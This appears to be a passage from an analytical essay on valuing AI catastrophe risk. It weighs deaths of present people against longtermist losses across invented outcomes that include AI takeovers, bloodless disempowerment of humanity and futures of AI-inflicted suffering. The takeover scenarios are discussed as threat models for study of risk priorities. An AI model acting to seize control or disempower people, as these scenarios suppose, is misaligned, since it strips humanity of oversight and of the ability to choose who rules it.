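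The same question decides how the invented forecaster should use Bostrom's model, with the forecast as the risk of launching today. If all survivors get 1,400 years, the loss is the 8.25% who die, and with risk falling by 10% a year the model's optimal choice is to launch immediately. If people in B, C and D go on ageing and dying as they do now, they lose 1,360 of those 1,400 years. The loss is then almost exactly 25%, and the optimal wait is nearly three years. By this measure, a comfortable life under AI rule without the medicine is almost as bad as extinction, but few people who had to choose between the two would agree.

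### Who takes the gamble

Bostrom's models add up years of life regardless of who gets them. One critic of the paper pointed out that the broader definition of P(doom) would seem to justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic works, since that averages 42 years per person. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that he sees the present-people view as only one part of a more complex ethical view.

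Another objection is that people may have better prospects than 40 more years of life even without superintelligence, because medicine could slow ageing, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Bostrom accepts that this would matter a great deal. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results hold only for readers who think it improbable.

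People alive today also care about more than their own lifespans. Jones notes that his models treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the risk of extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) give a reason in *The Paradox of Doom*. Having children is a partial hedge against one's own death but no protection against extinction. A parent of young children could therefore reject a gamble that looks good for each member of the family considered separately.

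The comparison with surgery fails because a heart patient consents to the operation and bears its risk, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for eight billion people with conflicting interests. In Bostrom's models, the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. He argues that giving priority to the worst off favours speed, but an early launch would still expose healthy children to a risk of death for other people's benefit. Some of the older people who are supposed to benefit object too, including Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead* and calls arguments for accelerating AI under present conditions "abhorrent".

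The value of a statistical life has a related weakness. Much of the evidence for it comes from workers who took dangerous jobs for higher pay, but most people whom an AI disaster would kill have neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it. Even if the figure measures how much they value their safety, it doesn't justify imposing the risk on them.

*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that the political leaders and heads of AI companies who make the decisions may also have exceptionally little fear of existential risk, or feel forced by their rivals to take it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques could then backfire by making a launch attractive to someone who would otherwise have been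 too afraid.

People who favor building AI quickly respond that a delay would also lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to it. A patient who dies of cancer during a pause might have lived if the AI had come sooner. Such deaths count against a pause, although on many moral views, exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. A worldwide vote would address the complaint that a few executives are deciding for everyone, but people who voted no and children too young to vote would still face the same risk as those who voted yes.

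## Expected loss when future generations count

An AI disaster could affect far more people than the eight billion alive today. *Longtermist accounting* measures loss by the value of the whole future, including people not yet born. By this measure, a takeover that kills nobody can be almost as bad as the death of everyone. The argument has four premises:

1. A good life counts equally whenever it takes place.
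2. The future could contain vastly more good lives than the present.
3. Whoever controls civilisation once superintelligence exists may decide what happens to nearly all of that future.
4. A future run by AIs that took power against people's wishes would be worth little.

If all four are true, a takeover destroys most of the future's value whether or not anyone survives. Killing the survivors too would add the loss of one planet's people and their descendants, which is tiny compared with the value already lost.

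*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends the first premise, that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens. The first two premises explain why extinction would be so bad, and the other two, which are much easier to doubt, extend the argument to outcomes that people survive.

### Killing 99% and killing everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

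With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people and the second would kill 83 million more. Anyone who counts only those deaths has to agree with the majority. But if 100 trillion people could live in the future, and the survivors of the first war would recover, the additional loss from the second war is about 12,000 times the loss from the first. Rendall cites an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse", which implies a future of about eight quadrillion people.

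Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors recovering. In outcome B, 30% of people survive but never regain control. If AI-run futures are worth little, fewer people die in B than in Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, but the long-term loss is close to that of his war that kills everyone.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while others would regret the lost achievements in science, the arts and the struggle for a just world. The second group might consider outcome C a fairly small loss, because rich humans on Earth could keep composing music and doing mathematics for a billion years, and a few billion people at a time may be enough for the highest achievements. But their progress towards a just society would be less secure, since they could never choose who rules them.

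People had a similar argument during the Cold War about whether it was better to be "red or dead". McMahan (1986) objected that the question was too narrow, mainly because it ignored what nuclear war would do to future generations. Counting those generations strengthens the case for surviving under Soviet rule, because an empire can fall and leave its subjects' descendants free. Counting them gives much less support to surviving under AI rule that lasts as long as civilisation does.

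### How large the future could be

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They use these estimates of how many people could live:

| Scenario | Duration | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
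| The same, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁸ |
| Humanity settles the solar system | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| The same, with digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ a reasonable minimum for the expected number of future lives. They also test their argument on 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), a figure that excludes any chance of space settlement or digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers).

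Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that a utilitarian should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of settling space quickly. Every year of delay loses lives that could have existed, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny share of the total, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for expansion that fails or goes wrong, as in outcome C, rather than for delay.

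In Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only people alive today, the best delay is eight months if the risk is 20% now and falls by 10% a year. Suppose instead that the only loss from waiting is the one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies that Toby Ord says we lose each year. The best delay is then about 175 years, by which time the risk has fallen to roughly two in a billion. Other dangers during the wait would shorten the best delay, and nobody knows whether the world could hold back that long.

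If only people alive today count, it seems to follow that AI should be slowed down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has criticised this policy because humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century if it accepted a 1% risk every year. Another commenter replied that humanity probably won't face this choice repeatedly, because there may be no more trade-offs of this kind once superintelligence exists.

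### The invented forecaster's loss

The third premise is that control over the future may last. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "persistent state" for a condition in which the world would remain for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, because software doesn't age, can copy itself, and could watch all of society for signs of rebellion. The ruler's goals might also come from a human. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, a dictator uses superintelligence to dominate the world and then hands power to an AI that shares the dictator's ideology.

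Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance, over the coming century, of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse. They call this figure very cautious, citing two surveys with medians of 5%. One survey asked about extinction and the other about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, so neither shows how likely people are to survive but lose control. This mismatch barely weakens their case, because 0.1% is a fiftieth of 5%.

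The invented forecaster assigns outcomes A to D a combined probability of 25%. If AI-run futures are worth nothing, each outcome loses the whole future, so the expected loss is 25% of the future's value. C and D make up 16 of those 25 points, or 64%, although they add no deaths. If AI-run futures are worth half as much as human-run ones, the expected loss is 12.5%, and C and D still make up 64% of it. In both cases, D counts as an AI-run future, which may be wrong if the lost influence went to institutions that nobody controls.

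E is different because humans stay in control. It affects the long-term future only if civilisation never recovers from losing 15% of its people. If the chance of that is 2%, E adds 3% × 2%, or 0.06% of the future's value, to the expected loss. This is much smaller than 25%, but 0.06% of 100 trillion lives is still 60 billion. E adds only 36 million expected deaths to the present-day total, so a longtermist would worry about it almost entirely because of the small chance that humanity never recovers.

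### Decisions that don't depend on the extinction share

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that, on typical worldviews, people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because a takeover would probably make the long-term future much less good even if everybody lived. Paul Christiano's priorities don't depend much on that chance either.

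Longtermist accounting supports including outcomes that many humans survive in the probability of doom. In the earlier example, Greenblatt and John Clark Levin both put the probability of a takeover at 37%, but their probabilities of extinction were 9% and 29%. If AI-run futures are worth nothing, both should expect to lose 37% of the future's value to a takeover. They would then have the same reason to prevent one, and their disagreement about the death toll need not affect how they spend their time.

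The death toll still matters to anyone who gives a lot of weight to people alive today. The difference between a takeover that kills 25% of people in expectation and one that kills 90% is about 5.4 billion deaths, though Greenblatt says it shouldn't matter much. Similarly, when Christiano wrote that a 50% chance of misaligned AI killing everyone was "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance, a critic replied that the 95% chance should be almost twice as alarming.

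Christiano replied that losing control with a 50% chance of dying was perhaps 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance. Taken literally, this means that certain death for everyone would add about 2.3 times as much alarm as the loss of control itself. On a purely longtermist view it would add almost nothing, so Christiano's reply seems to give present lives much more weight than that view does. He also thought the difference between the two cases was small compared with the disagreement over whether a takeover could happen at all.

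The extinction share also matters to people who value the Earth itself, including its cultures and wild places. They might find C tolerable and A terrible, whatever happens in other galaxies. They would also want to know whether the AIs preserved the planet, which the extinction share doesn't measure.

People who discount the future have the clearest reason to disagree. At a discount rate of 1% a year, with a constant population, everything that happens more than a thousand years from now makes up about 0.004% of the future's total value. Most of what humans lose in C lies much further off, so on this view C destroys very little of that value, while A still destroys nearly all of it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument fails with even a modest discount rate like this. They say that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later, but in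 a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed.

### What an AI-run future is worth

The conclusion that C is as bad as A depends mostly on the fourth premise. If an AI-run future is worth a fraction v of a human-run one, the invented forecaster's expected loss from A to D is 25% × (1 − v).

| Value of an AI-run future (v) | Expected loss from A to D |
|---|---|
| −20% | 30% |
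| 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 100% | none |
| 120% | a gain of 5% |

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a case where v is zero, a society with highly advanced technology but nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. *Unpicking Extinction* objects that he never explains what would be bad about such a society, or for whom. A longtermist can answer that although nobody there would suffer, the same resources could have supported an enormous number of good lives.

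AI successors may also have lives that matter. Greaves and MacAskill note that a ruling superintelligence would probably create a huge workforce, and that the workers' welfare could count even if nearly all of them were AIs. The largest estimates of the future population already count digital minds as people, so anyone who relies on those estimates can't dismiss an AI civilisation just because its citizens are digital. They need a reason to think that those citizens would live badly or wouldn't be conscious.

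One LessWrong commenter thought AIs would probably look after the galaxies better than people would, and so worried about human deaths but not about existential risk in Bostrom's sense. That is possible, but nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want, and "better" presumably means by the commenter's own standards. A v between 0% and 100% seems a more natural guess than either extreme, though no evidence narrows it down.

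If AI-run futures can have positive or negative value, a takeover could be better or worse than extinction. A pathogen that killed everyone before anybody built powerful AI might leave the universe empty. A takeover would be better than that if the AIs flourished, and worse if they filled the galaxies with suffering. AIs would control the same galaxies whether their takeover killed everyone or no one, so the two outcomes would have nearly equal long-term value if the AIs were otherwise alike. But AIs that spare people may be more likely to have decent values.

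In a 2026 online discussion, William MacAskill gave a probability below 1% to an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and above 50% to one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of our civilisation. He thinks that if a biological disaster killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. He expects the human species to continue in most futures where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to settle space in essentially all of them, so on his view preventing a takeover is mainly about who guides the future.

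### If the future is smaller

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the second premise. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is high should often place less value on reducing it. Suppose the risk is r in every century and each century that humanity survives is worth V. The expected value of the future is then

V × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If r stays at one in six, Ord's estimate for all causes, humanity can expect only five more centuries. Removing this century's risk would add just one more, because the same danger would return in the next. The gain is the same for any r, because a high P(doom) makes disaster more likely but also leaves less future to protect, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

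Longtermists usually reply that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall steeply if we get through it. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a fall, which would have to be very large and long-lasting. He also criticises estimates that assume a vast population, since populations may shrink as people grow richer. Greaves and MacAskill mention that possibility, but point out that even a small chance of a huge future dominates the average. A 1% chance that, after this century, the risk drops permanently to one in a million per century would add about 10,000 centuries to the expected total.

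That reply makes the conclusion depend on a probability nobody can estimate well. Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with people who don't want tiny chances of speculative futures to decide the question, so they also use a figure of 100 trillion lives. With it, they calculate that $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. But the 100 trillion people all live on Earth, which humans keep in outcome C, so the calculation applies to extinction and very bad takeovers but not to takeovers like C.

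A smaller future reduces the loss from some outcomes more than others. Suppose humanity would never have left Earth, and treat life without control as 10% worse than life with it. A still loses everything, so its expected loss is 5%. If the population in B stays at 30% of its former size, B's expected loss is about 2.9%. C and D together add only 1.6%, so their share of the total expected loss falls from 64% to about 17%. Someone who accepts Thorstad's doubts about the size of the future can still think extinction is terrible, but has little reason to think C is almost as bad.

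### People who may never exist

A different objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On *person-affecting views*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people who die in it, but it isn't worse for the trillions who would have lived later, because they never exist. The loss from A is then the lives of the people alive when it happens, so the calculation is again close to one that counts only the present generation.

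Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI risk still matters on many person-affecting views. After a takeover there will probably still be a large population, and people today can affect how well its members live. On "wide" person-affecting views, the lives in one possible population can be compared with the lives in another even if the individuals are different, so a badly run future can count as a great loss. "Narrow" views rule out that comparison, which is why Greaves and MacAskill find them implausible.

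On a wide view, a future full of miserable AIs could be worse than an empty universe, even if adding happy people to an empty one would do no good. The objection therefore weakens the case against extinction more than the case against some takeovers. It also makes C hard to rank, because the humans in C live well but C doesn't specify how the AIs live.

Rejecting person-affecting views raises problems too. If extra happy lives always make the world better, it seems that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone is very happy. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted that he hadn't found a theory of population ethics that avoided it and solved the related problems. He therefore had no complete theory to support his confident judgement that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99%.

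### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025) treat surviving and achieving a good future as separate problems. In one example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it gets if it survives is worth 10% of the best it could achieve. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

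MacAskill counts any near-total loss of value this century as a failure to survive, so C could be a failure even though everyone lives. The invented forecaster gives humans a 75% chance of keeping control. If human-run futures reach only 10% of their potential and AI-run ones are worth nothing, the forecaster's expected loss from A to D is 2.5% of the best possible value (25% × 10%). The expected loss from mediocre human-run futures is 67.5% (75% × 90%), 27 times as much. The usual longtermist calculation leaves out this second loss because it measures losses against an ordinary human-run future.

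The result depends heavily on the assumption that people would achieve 10% of what is possible. If they would achieve 90%, MacAskill's example gives a loss of 18% from failing to survive and 8% from failing to flourish, so survival becomes the larger problem. He defends low figures by arguing that a society could be rich, free and peaceful yet waste most of its potential through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. Critics can reply that people who stay in control can correct such mistakes later, but MacAskill worries that decisions made soon after superintelligence arrives may be hard to reverse.

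The size of a problem also doesn't show how easy it is to solve. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the modest longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more far-reaching version, and don't decide which is more plausible. Preventing extinction fits the modest version well. Improving a future that may last trillions of years, when people disagree about what would improve it, requires much more confidence.

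Some people in the field already give priority to questions of control. MacAskill asked 16 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security which problems deserved a capable person's time. Their top choice was people using AI to concentrate power, a danger that need not kill anyone. Misaligned AI came second and biological risks fifth. The group was far too small to represent anyone else.

### Futures worse than extinction

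The calculation so far assigns the worst possible future a value of zero, but a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. Greenblatt mentions that AIs might mistreat people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about those people. Christiano doubts that misaligned AI is the main source of extreme future suffering, since people could cause it too.

Even a small chance of such a future can matter if it is bad enough. Suppose one of the nine percentage points that the invented forecaster gives to C is for futures as bad as a good future is good. The expected loss then rises from 25% to 26%. If those futures were a hundred times as bad, it would rise to 125%, and they would account for most of it. No published P(doom) discussed so far separates these futures from milder forms of disempowerment, so readers can't tell whether a forecaster has considered them.

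### The ranking under each method

If futures worse than nothing are left out, counting deaths ranks the invented forecaster's outcome A first and C and D last, while longtermist accounting ranks C first and E last. Longtermist accounting treats A to D as equal losses, so it ranks those four by probability alone, and A would come first for a forecaster who thought it more likely than C. Valuing AI-run futures at half instead of nothing doesn't change the order.

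| Outcome | Expected deaths today | Rank by deaths | Future value lost if AI-run futures are worth nothing | Future value lost if they are worth half | Rank by future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Everyone dies after a takeover | 400 million | 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 3 |
| B. Takeover, 70% die | 224 million | 2 | 4% | 2% | 4 |
| C. Bloodless takeover | none | 4 (tied) | 9% | 4.5% | 1 |
| D. Gradual loss of influence | none | 4 (tied) | 7% | 3.5% | 2 |
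| E. Disaster kills 15%, humans keep control | 36 million | 3 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 5 |
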